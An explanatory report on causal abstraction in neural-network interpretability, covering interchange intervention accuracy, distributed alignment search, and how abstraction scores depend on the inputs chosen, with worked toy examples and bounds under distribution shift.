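# Causal abstractions of neural networks and the inputs on which they hold

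## Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Causal abstraction is a framework for making precise, testable claims that a neural network carries out a simpler algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which researchers use a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. The algorithm may be as short as "add the first two inputs, then add the third", even though the network can have billions of internal numbers. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a quantity in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

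Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network. Researchers have the network's weights, and they can read any activation (the number that a unit takes on for a given input), overwrite it and observe the effect. Those facts alone do not give an explanation that a person can follow. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned existing theories of when one causal model summarises another into an experimental method. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network, looks for the places inside the network that might hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and tests each candidate by intervening on it.

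### The network and the algorithm as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that compute each variable from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. Interventions let us answer questions such as "what would the output have been if this quantity had been 9?"

A neural network fits the definition of a causal model exactly. Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the weighted sums and simple functions that produce each layer from the one before. Nothing in it is random, so the same input under the same intervention always gives the same output. The proposed algorithm, called the high-level model, is also a causal model, but a much smaller one.

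Take a network that receives three numbers x, y and z and outputs their sum. It has three internal units. The first stores x, the second stores y, the third stores z, and the output adds them up. A researcher who cannot see this at a glance proposes the following high-level model:

- S = x + y
- output = S + z

The example adapts one that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 to explain the method. A natural hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, since a person would probably do the sum that way. That algorithm gets every answer right, but so do algorithms that add y and z first, or x and z first, or all three numbers at once, so correct answers don't show how the network computes the sum. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) lists seven candidate high-level models for this task.

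To compare the two models, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's internal state to variables of the high-level model. The term comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for the function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates before this matching. Most researchers keep that function linear. An alignment map may leave out parts of the network. Suppose the map matches the first unit to S and the third to z, and leaves out the second. The researcher is then testing the claim that the first unit holds x + y.

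Looking at the unit's values is a poor way to check. If every input in the researcher's collection happens to have y = 0, the first unit equals x + y on all of them, and a probe (a small model trained to read a quantity off a network's activations) would recover x + y from that unit without error. A probe can also detect a quantity that the network doesn't use. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network designed so that a certain quantity cannot affect the output, yet a probe still detects it. Causal abstraction therefore tests units by intervening on them.

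### The interchange intervention

Pîslar and colleagues note that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to test. One could set the first unit to any number, such as −3.7, but if x and y are always digits, that value has no meaning under the hypothesis, because no two digits add up to −3.7. The standard practice is therefore to copy in a value that the network produced on another input, which does have a meaning. For example, a value from a run on (4, 5, 6) stands for 4 + 5 = 9 under the hypothesis. The input being processed is called the base input, and the input that supplies the copied value is called the source input.

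An interchange intervention on the variable S goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the source input and record the activation at the place that the alignment map assigns to S.
2. Run the network on the base input. When the computation reaches that place, overwrite the activation there with the recorded one, let the rest of the network carry on, and note the output.
3. Do the same in the high-level model: compute S on the source input, put that value of S into the run on the base input, and note the output.
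4. Compare the two outputs.

Three pairs of inputs illustrate this in the example. The copied quantity is S in the algorithm and the content of the first unit in the network.

| Base | Source | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 6) | (4 + 0) + 3 = 7 | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | no |
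| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 2, 6) | (4 + 2) + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | yes |

The second row shows the error in the hypothesis. Copying S carries over both the 4 and the 5 from the source, but copying the first unit carries over only the 4, and the network still uses the base input's y, which is 2. The same error has no effect in the first row because both inputs have the same y. In the third row, it also happens to have no effect.

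The procedure is the same for language models, except that the inputs are text and the intervention overwrites a vector, or part of one, at some layer and word position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, works through an example of two-digit addition. The base prompt is "17+25=", the source prompt is "30+47=", and the high-level variable is the carry. The carry is 1 in the base problem, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 in the source problem, because 0 + 7 = 7. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. If overwriting the candidate part of the language model also changes its answer to 32, that is some evidence that this part holds the carry.

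### The score

One agreement proves little. For an exact abstraction the outputs would have to match for every base input, every source input and every variable of the high-level model (the formal definitions vary, and some ask for more). Trained networks rarely pass so strict a test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore defined a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy or IIA: the share of interchange interventions after which network and high-level model give the same output. For a single variable it reads

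IIA = (1 / |P|) × Σ 1[ N(b, s) = A(b, s) ], where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in P.

Here P is a set of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s, and |P| is the number of pairs. N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. In the original definition, P contains every ordered pair of inputs. This is feasible for three digits, which give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, but not for English sentences, so in practice researchers use a sample. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) still names this measure as a criterion for the quality of an abstraction, taken over a distribution of interventions.

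For the three-number network one can work the score out by hand. Write the base input as (x, y, z) and the source input as (x′, y′, z′). After the swap,

- the algorithm outputs x′ + y′ + z,
- the network outputs x′ + y + z.

The outputs agree exactly when y = y′, regardless of x and z. IIA is therefore the probability that two inputs drawn at random have the same y, so it can change with the input distribution even when the network, the algorithm and the alignment map stay the same. If y is always 0, IIA is 100%. If y takes each of the ten digits equally often, IIA is 10%. If y is 0 in 95% of inputs and the other nine digits share the remaining 5% equally, IIA is about 90%, which many people would take for a good approximation.

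The network's ordinary answers are correct throughout, but IIA measures something different from task accuracy. Task accuracy compares the network's output with the right answer when there is no intervention, while IIA compares it with the algorithm's output after an internal value has been replaced. Geiger and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that if base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to agreement between the outputs of the two models. Only 1,000 of the million pairs of three-digit inputs have the same base and source. The other 999,000 test whether the network still matches the algorithm after a value from a different input is swapped in, which task accuracy does not measure.

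When Geiger and colleagues introduced the measure, they illustrated the gap with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1. Its first unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q and its second holds 0.05p + 0.5q. The network outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1, which happens only if both inputs are 1, so its task accuracy is perfect. The hypothesis is that the first unit stands for p and the second for q. Copying the first unit's value from the source input (1, 0) into the run on the base input (0, 1) gives a total of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm outputs "true", because it now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base. The network's total exceeds 1 only when each unit also gets its small contribution from the other input. The network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs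 for each of two variables), for an IIA of 81.25%.

A hypothesis can also get a perfect score without explaining how the network adds. One such hypothesis is that some part of the network holds the complete sum x + y + z, which the output then repeats. It is bound to do well if that part is large enough, because copying everything relevant from the source produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model.

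### Distributed alignment search

So far the alignment map has matched variables with whole units, but there is no good reason to expect trained networks to be organized this way. One unit may help represent several quantities, and one quantity may be spread over many units. Even if each variable did correspond to whole units, someone would still have to find the right ones among very many combinations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment map by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction used to train networks.

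DAS treats the activations of a layer as a point in space, with one axis per unit, and looks for better axes. An intervention then has three steps. Rotate the base activations and the source activations into the new axes. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and keep the rest. Rotate back to the original axes and let the network continue. In a formula, with h_b and h_s for the two activation vectors and W for a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one,

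h_new = h_b + W Wᵀ (h_s − h_b).

The product W Wᵀ picks out the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace, so only that part moves from source to base.

For each pair of inputs, the training label is the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap in that model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after its swap matches the label as often as possible. It changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of dimensions k, although a later variant, boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace.

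In the three-number network, DAS can repair the failed hypothesis by rotating the plane of the first two units by 45 degrees. One new axis then measures their sum and stands for S, while the other measures their difference. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 0, 6), the swap imposes the source run's sum of 4 and keeps the base run's difference, with the second unit exceeding the first by 1. This sets the first unit to 1.5 and the second to 2.5. No whole-number input would produce those values, but the network's output is 1.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 7, which matches the algorithm's (4 + 0) + 3 = 7. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so this alignment has an IIA of 100% whatever values y takes.

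Whether the network "computes x + y" then depends partly on what "computes" means. No unit stores the sum, yet the output depends on x and y only through it, and one can set the sum by hand and get the predicted result. A different alignment makes the problem clearer. If the first two units together stand for S and are swapped at once, the accuracy is also 100%, but the swap moves x and y as separate values. Geiger and colleagues found the same problem in the language model BERT, on a task about whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace with a perfect score for the variable "the first word entails the second", as *dog* entails *mammal*, and then found that the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. They concluded that the subspace was a data structure holding two words, and that the network had not encoded the entailment relation itself there.

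The choice of inputs matters for DAS because it determines both the alignment map and its score. Suppose a one-dimensional DAS is trained on the three-number network with inputs that all have y = 0. A little algebra shows that only the first unit alone and the 45-degree direction reach 100% on these inputs. The training data don't favour either direction, so which one gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. When y varies evenly over ten digits, the 45-degree direction still scores 100%, but the first unit scores 10%.

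DAS found structure in trained networks that earlier searches had missed. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take in four objects and decide whether the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. The hypothesis was that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. A brute-force search over groups of units reached an IIA of 0.60 at best. DAS reached between 0.88 and 1.00 in the first layer, depending on the sizes of the layer and the subspace. The DAS scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they show that a good alignment exists for those input pairs but not how well it would work on others.

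Pîslar and colleagues tested a real counterpart to the three-number example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, and used DAS to look for each candidate intermediate result at each layer. They could locate x, y and z separately through layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In between, the partial sums got middling scores, with x + y ahead of y + z and x + z, probably because the model processes the input from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. They then ask whether an explanation is mostly right if 70% of interventions succeed, or whether it could still be "a completely misleading explanation". In the three-number network, an IIA of 70% could come from a hypothesis that is exactly right on most inputs and wrong on an identifiable set of others, or from one that is wrong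 about the mechanism everywhere but is tested on inputs where the error seldom shows.

### From tested inputs to untested ones

Causal abstraction is appealing partly because it might help where ordinary testing falls short. In an introduction to the method published by the Stanford AI Lab, its developers begin by noting that a model can do well on held-out test examples and still behave unsystematically when the inputs differ from those of the evaluation. IIA is supposed to be a stricter check. Geiger and colleagues open their paper on DAS by saying that a faithful algorithm "can provide guarantees about how the model will behave".

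IIA is an average over inputs that somebody chose. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, a paper on faster ways to find alignments, say that a high score is evidence for an alignment on the pairs that researchers tested, but is not enough to prove that the abstraction is exact. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add that a single score reveals little about which inputs a hypothesis holds for. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the score as an expectation over a stated distribution of base and source inputs and a stated rule for drawing the interventions. On that view, an IIA reported without the distribution and the rule is incomplete, just as a survey result is incomplete without the population.

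A researcher who has only seen inputs with y = 0 will report that the first unit holds x + y, with an IIA of 100%. Testing more of these inputs will not reveal the mistake, and neither will checking the network's answers, which stay correct when y varies. In this report, shifted inputs are inputs drawn by a different rule from those used to fit the alignment map. The two main questions in the rest of the subject are how an abstraction's score changes on shifted inputs and whether a good score on tested inputs can ever justify trusting the abstraction on untested ones.

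## Where the choice of inputs enters the definitions

Researchers use the name "causal abstraction" for several conditions, some much stricter than others. All of them compare two results. To get the first, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates its final state into values of the algorithm's variables. To get the second, the researcher translates the intervention and carries it out in the algorithm. If the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, the two results are the same. The conditions differ in which inputs and interventions they cover, and in how much disagreement they allow.

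### Every input and every intervention

Write N*(b, i) for the values of all the network's variables when it runs on input b under intervention i, and A* for the same thing in the algorithm. A function τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. The exact condition is

τ(N*(b, i)) = A*(b, ω(i)) for every input b and every allowed intervention i.

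*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines constructive abstraction, the strictest common version of causal abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and an intervention may set all the variables in a group to any values. In one example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. There are about 573 million ways to choose 20 yes-voters from a group of 33, and setting the group to any of them must produce the same winner as setting its count to 20 in the high-level model.

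The three-number network meets this condition if its first two units together stand for S and τ adds them. If the two units are set to 100 and −3.7, values that no digits would produce, the network outputs 96.3 + z, as does the algorithm with S = 96.3.

Beckers and Halpern require the relation between two models to hold for all distributions of inputs, and they prove that this is equivalent to agreement on each input. They do so because an older definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, compares only the probabilities of outcomes under a given distribution. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can then count as transformations of each other. This happens if all the probability is on one input, the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, and every state of each model is mapped to the state that the other one reaches. The older definition also places no constraint on how the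 high-level model behaves on inputs with zero probability.

### Only the values that inputs produce

Nobody can try every real number in every unit of a trained network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a weaker condition, interchange abstraction, for what researchers can check in practice. With G for the group of network variables that stands for the algorithm's variable V, it reads

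τ(N*(b, G ← G(s))) = A*(b, V ← V(s)) for every base input b and every source input s.

Here G(s) and V(s) are the values that G and V take on the source input. The full definition also covers several variables at once, each with its own source input. Lorenz and Tull show that this definition is constructive abstraction restricted to internal values that arise from inputs.

A small change to the three-number network makes one condition hold and the other fail. Suppose the output is still the sum of the three units, except that it is 0 whenever the first unit exceeds 100. If all inputs are digits, no source input can give the first unit a value above 100, so the interchange condition holds for the two units together. Constructive abstraction fails, because setting the units to 101 and −95 gives 0 instead of 6 + z. This difference matters once the network is given three-digit numbers.

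The set of inputs also determines what an internal value means. In the construction by Geiger and colleagues, an internal value stands for whatever value the algorithm's variable has on the inputs that produce it, and a value that no input produces has no meaning. They note that the abstraction doesn't hold if two inputs produce the same internal value but different values of the algorithm's variable. The hypothesis that the first unit holds x + y fails for this reason. The inputs (1, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 3) both put a 1 in that unit, but S is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. One can find this conflict without running any interventions, but only if the set contains inputs with different values of y.

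When the inputs are few, researchers can check the condition completely. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of objects, where each object has one of three shapes. This gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each variable has 81² = 6,561 swaps from a single source. Setting both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. They ran code to verify that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Even with an unlimited supply of inputs, researchers can't test every intervention that constructive abstraction covers. Sutter and colleagues prove that, for a fixed alignment map, the interventions that inputs can produce are countable, meaning that one could number them one by one, while the real numbers to which one could set a unit are uncountable.

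*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a still narrower condition. It defines an algorithm as a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on all pairs in a given dataset, which the researchers wrote themselves. An abstraction could be exact in this sense on one list of prompts and fail on every prompt outside it.

### Averages and worst cases

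Approximate abstraction replaces exact agreement with a measure of how far off the algorithm is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from a distance d between two states of the high-level model and take the largest one:

max over b and i of d( τ(N*(b, i)), A*(b, ω(i)) ) ≤ α.

The algorithm is then an approximate abstraction with error at most α, and when α = 0 the condition is exact. The researcher has to choose d, and can give zero weight to any variable they don't care about.

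If the inputs have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over inputs but still take the worst intervention. Another of their measures ignores small errors and gives the probability of an error of at least a chosen size. They also argue that judging an abstraction by its worst intervention can be too harsh, because abstractions are often meant to leave out rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not normally consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest until the average comes out right. They therefore propose an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention.

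Geiger and colleagues leave all of these choices open. Their approximate transformation is a single number,

S over i ∼ P of Sim( τ(N*(i)), A*(ω(i)) ),

where Sim compares two states, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a summary such as the average (not the variable S of the example). Choosing the base input counts as an intervention too, so i includes it. If Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the summary is the average, the result is IIA. They suggest that for safety some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation, while others need less.

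Whether a hypothesis is accepted can depend on the choice of summary. The table below applies four summaries to the hypothesis that the first unit of the three-number network holds x + y. The error of a swap is the difference between the two outputs, which equals the difference between the base's y and the source's y.

| Values of y in the inputs | IIA | Average error | Average error for the worst source | Largest error |
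|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 in 95%, other digits share 5% | 90% | 0.48 | 8.75 | 9 |
| each digit equally often | 10% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 9 |

The hypothesis looks far better by IIA and average error when y is nearly always 0. It looks worse by the average error for the worst source, since it is badly wrong for almost every base when the source has y = 9. The largest error depends only on which values of y can occur, not how often. Choosing a convenient mix of inputs therefore does less to improve a worst-case result, but that result still does not cover inputs the researcher left out. The worst case is also hard to find by sampling, which is probably one reason researchers mostly report averages.

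### The two distributions behind IIA

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on a distribution over inputs and another over interventions. The intervention distribution determines which variables the researcher changes, whether one at a time or several together, and to what values. The new values come from source inputs, so how the researcher pairs base inputs with source inputs affects both distributions.

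The score depends heavily on which inputs are paired. The earlier network that computes the logical AND of p and q from two slightly mixed units matches the algorithm on 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. In 24 of these swaps the algorithm's answer stays the same, for example because the other input is 0 and the result is "false" either way. On the 8 swaps that should change the answer, the network and the algorithm agree only 4 times. A researcher who tested only those 8 would report 50% for the same network, algorithm and alignment map. A unit with no influence on the output would score 75% on the full set, because it would be right on the 24 swaps that leave the answer unchanged, so 81.25% is not impressive.

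Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, comes with its own rule for choosing interventions. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method takes a base input and then replaces values throughout the network, in two ways:

- For a part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, it copies the value from a randomly chosen input.
- For a part that stands for a variable of the hypothesis, it copies the value from a random input on which that variable has the same value as on the base.

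All of the hypothesis's variables keep their values, so if the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the fraction of its original performance that the network retains. The rule also preserves the distribution of inputs to each node of the hypothesis. Each value of a variable occurs among the base inputs at its usual frequency, and the rule then picks a random input with that value as the source, so over many runs the sources follow the same distribution as ordinary data.

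One hypothesis is that the first unit holds x + y and the second is irrelevant. For the base (1, 2, 3), x + y is 3. The source (3, 0, 6) has the same sum and puts a 3 in the first unit. The second unit can take its value from any input, and (4, 5, 6) supplies a 5. The third unit keeps its value of 3, so the network outputs 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 instead of 6. The output is correct only if the two source inputs have the same y. The probability of that is 100%, 90% or 10% for the three distributions in the table, the same as IIA. A fixed rule for interventions therefore does not remove the dependence on inputs.

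Causal scrubbing tests whether inputs with the same value of a variable are interchangeable. Unlike an interchange intervention on S, it doesn't test what happens when the variable changes. It can also reveal very little when few inputs share a value. For a sum of 18, the digits x and y must both be 9, so the first unit always keeps its value.

### One score for two kinds of input

Suppose now that only two values of y occur. A share p of the inputs has y = 0, and the rest have y = 5. On inputs with y = 0 the first unit holds x + y exactly. On inputs with y = 5 it holds x + y − 5, and the second unit adds the missing 5 afterwards. Swaps of the first unit therefore succeed within each type and fail between the types. Both inputs belong to the y = 0 type with probability p² and to the y = 5 type with probability (1 − p)², so

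IIA = p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.9 the score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, even though the network is the same. With more than two types, the score is the sum of the squared shares, so ten equally common digits gave 10%.

One can also use the formula to work back from an IIA to the proportions of the types. Two such types in proportions of about 82 to 18 would give an IIA of 70%, the figure that Pîslar and colleagues found hard to interpret. Many other kinds of failure give the same number, so it doesn't show that there are two types. Finding out requires looking for the types in the individual swaps, which is a research problem of its own.

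An average of 0.82 hides a large difference between the types. With sources drawn from the whole mixture, swaps succeed for 90% of the sources when the base has y = 0, but for only 10% when it has y = 5. The overall score would badly mislead someone whose inputs all belong to the rare type. A confidence interval doesn't help, since it applies only to the score for the mixture that was sampled.

More generally, each combination of types can have its own success rate. At p = 0.9, pairs of two common inputs make up 81% of the total, mixed pairs 18%, and pairs of two rare inputs 1%. If every swap between two rare inputs failed, the score would drop by one percentage point. A sample of 500 pairs would contain about five pairs of two rare inputs.

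### Four kinds of base and source pair

When the input distribution shifts, the base and the source can each come from either the fitting distribution or the shifted one. It is better to test these four combinations separately.

**Pairing an old base with an old source** tests whether the alignment works under the conditions in which the researcher found it. The pairs should still be different from those used for fitting. Chang and colleagues, for example, keep separate sets of pairs for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final score. This guards against an alignment that fits only particular pairs, but if all three sets follow the same rule, it doesn't test whether the alignment holds under a shift.

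The network processes a familiar base input, but one internal value comes from its run on an unfamiliar source input. This tests whether the network stores the variable in the expected place on new inputs, and in a form that the rest of the computation can use.

When the base input is new and the source input is old, the copied value is familiar but everything around it comes from a new input. This tests whether the later layers still use the location of the copied value in the same way.

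Taking both the base and the source from the new inputs tests whether the abstraction holds among those inputs. This test can succeed even if the network represents the variable differently on the new inputs than on the old ones.

Together, the four tests help locate a failure. The table shows the patterns for some simple cases. Real results will be less clean, because some swaps agree by chance.

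| What happens on new inputs | Old base, old source | Old base, new source | New base, old source | New base, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variable has the same form and the same use | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The stored value is wrong, but later layers still use it | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| The stored value is right, but later layers ignore it | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
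| The variable has a different form, which later layers can handle | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |

The three-number network with y = 0 on old inputs and y = 5 on new ones belongs in the bottom row. If the new inputs instead have y spread evenly over 1 to 9, both mixed tests still give 0%, but the test with two new inputs falls from 100% to 11%. The 45-degree alignment scores 100% on all four tests in either case.

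A network that passes both mixed tests can still fail when base and source are both new, because small errors from each can add up to a wrong answer. The tests with a new base also need a comparison without any swap. If the network often gets new inputs wrong even without a swap, it will disagree with the algorithm whatever value the researcher copies in, and a low score may have nothing to do with the variable under test.

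## What agreement on some inputs implies about others

Three of these four tests require samples of the new inputs, which a researcher may not have. Without further assumptions, even perfect agreement on the tested inputs implies nothing about any others.

### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. An internal variable copies x1, and the output copies that variable, so x2 has no effect on the output. The post then assumes that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, so x1 and x2 are always equal.

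The proposed high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the second copies the first and the third copies the second. Anyone who could see inside the model would match the first variable to x1. The post instead matches it to x2 and matches the other two variables correctly. This mismatched chain passes every test on (0, 0) and (1, 1). With no intervention, the model and the chain both output 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1). Setting the internal variable to 1 during the run on (0, 0) makes both output 1, and they also agree under the other settings. On (1, 0), however, the chain starts from x2 and predicts 0, while the model outputs 1.

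IIA does not distinguish the two alignments either. After a swap of the internal variable, the model outputs the source's x1 and the mismatched chain outputs the source's x2. These values are equal for all four pairs of tested inputs, so both alignments score 100%. If all four possible inputs are equally common, the mismatched chain agrees with the model on only 8 of the 16 pairs, so its IIA is 50%, while the correct alignment still scores 100%. According to the post, the definition of abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 theory paper has the same problem.

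A researcher can easily run a real network on (1, 0), but it is harder to notice that two quantities never vary separately in a set of prompts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what causal evidence can support in interpretability, gives the example of data in which every change of sentiment comes with a change of topic. The method it discusses cannot recover the two separately from such data. The paper uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. "The output copies x1" and "the output copies x2" are in the same class until someone tests (1, 0) or (0, 1).

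### Networks that differ only on untested inputs

A commenter on the post pointed out that one can build such an example from any model and any abstraction. The post's author restated the construction in a simpler form:

1. Number the tested inputs from 1 to n.
2. Build a second network that is the same as the first, except that its output rule also looks at the input.
3. On inputs 1 to n, let the output rule work as before.
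4. On every other input, let it return a fixed value that disagrees with the algorithm's answer on input n + 1.

Every run on a tested input, and every swap between two tested inputs, has the same result in both networks, so their scores are identical. But the algorithm is wrong about the second network on input n + 1. The construction requires only an output that the alignment map translates into something other than the algorithm's answer. For the three-number network, which has so far received only digits, the extra rule could be "output 0 if x is above 9".

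The worst-case error, the average error and the causal scrubbing score are also the same for both networks, because they depend only on runs that start from tested inputs.

The construction proves that such networks exist, but gives no reason to think that training often produces them. It also applies only to someone who relies on the score. A researcher who has the weights could in principle find the extra rule in them, which is why proofs that cover all inputs work from the weights. The post's author was not surprised by the construction and thinks there was never much reason to expect guarantees about other inputs. The author still considers the lack of guarantees underappreciated, and thinks people in the field should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

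### Whether a narrow explanation is wrong

The post makes a different objection, that the mismatched chain is wrong even about (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model outputs 1 on (1, 1) because x1 is 1. An explanation that attributes the output to x2 gives the right output but the wrong cause, which is why it fails on (1, 0).

Another reader replied that this standard may be too strict. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on inputs that are easy to construct. If an explanation had to hold on those inputs too, nobody could explain the network's typical behaviour. The reader would accept a narrow explanation if it states the condition under which it holds, which here is x1 = x2. The author agreed that the chain's predictions are correct under this condition, but denied that this makes the chain a good account of the mechanism.

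It seems right to side with the author on the mechanism.

Suppose someone disconnects x2 from everything after it and runs the model on (1, 1). If x2 were the cause, the output should change, but it stays at 1. This test exposes the mistake on an already tested input because it uses an intervention outside the post's definition, which covers only interventions on the internal variable. The reader's proposal is still enough for someone who wants predictions, provided people can check its condition. It is easy to check whether x1 = x2, but much harder to check whether a prompt resembles those in a dataset. A researcher who never noticed that x1 and x2 were always equal would not know to state the condition at all.

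In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attributed much of this to unsettled terminology. One common pattern was to generalise a finding from a single input distribution. In their example, an experiment that changes a model's activations can support the claim that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

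### How far a score can fall

When the new inputs overlap with the old ones, the abstraction's score on the old inputs limits how badly it can do on the new ones. Probability theory gives two elementary bounds that require no assumptions about the network.

The first uses the total variation distance d between the two input distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. One can always draw an old input and a new input together in such a way that each follows its own distribution and the two are the same input with probability 1 − d. Do this once for the base and once, independently, for the source. With probability (1 − d)², the old pair and the new pair are then identical, and so is the result of the swap. In the remaining cases the worst that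 can happen is that a success becomes a failure. Therefore

IIA_new ≥ IIA_old − (1 − (1 − d)²).

If the IIA is 0.95 and the distance is 0.1, the IIA on the new distribution is at least 0.95 − 0.19 = 0.76. It drops to exactly 0.76 if new inputs replace a tenth of the old ones, every swap involving a new input fails, and all the old failures were between inputs that remain.

The second bound applies if no input becomes more than w times as frequent as before. A pair of independently drawn inputs then becomes at most w² times as frequent. Adding up the failing pairs gives

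1 − IIA_new ≤ w² × (1 − IIA_old).

The table shows the lowest IIA that each bound allows on the new inputs.

| What is known about the shift | Old IIA of 95% | Old IIA of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.01 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| d = 0.1 | 76.0% | 80.9% |
| d = 0.5 | 20.0% | 24.9% |
| d = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| w = 1.5 | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| w = 2 | 80.0% | 99.6% |
| w = 10 | 0% | 90.0% |

The second bound is far more useful when failures are very rare, and a perfect score remains perfect for any finite w. But showing that failures are this rare takes a lot of data. Even if no swap fails, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent pairs to be 95% confident that IIA is at least 99.9%.

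Both bounds can be very loose. In the earlier example with two types of input, changing the proportions from 90:10 to 50:50 lowered IIA from 0.82 to 0.50. The distance d is 0.4, so the first bound only rules out scores below 0.18. The rare type becomes five times as frequent, so the second bound rules out nothing.

Both also assume that the researcher draws base and source independently. If the researcher pairs them by a rule, changing the rule can sharply lower the score even though every input remains as common as before. For example, the hypothesis that the first unit of the three-number network holds x + y scores 100% when the source has the same y as the base and 0% when it has a different y. A researcher who pairs inputs by a rule therefore has to measure the distance between the distributions of pairs.

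Both bounds are usually uninformative for the shifts that researchers care about most. If the new prompts all use a template or language that none of the old prompts use, no prompt occurs in both sets, so the distance is 1 and no finite w exists. The score can then be 100% on the old prompts and 0% on the new ones.

### When every input has been tested

If there are few possible inputs, a researcher can test every pair of them, so no extrapolation is needed. A perfect score then holds for every distribution over those inputs. Several different algorithms may still have a perfect score.

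The three-number network, for example, has the 45-degree alignment for x + y, an alignment for y + z that rotates the plane of the second and third units, and an alignment for x + z that rotates the plane of the first and third. All three work for any numbers, so we cannot tell from any choice of inputs which two numbers the network adds first. There may be no such pair, since the output adds all three units in one step.

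Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so they could calculate IIA over all 16 ordered pairs. They tested two algorithms:

- Compute "A or B" and "not both", then check that both are true.
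- Compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check that at least one is true.

Both had alignments with an IIA of 100%, and the two algorithms together had 159 of them.

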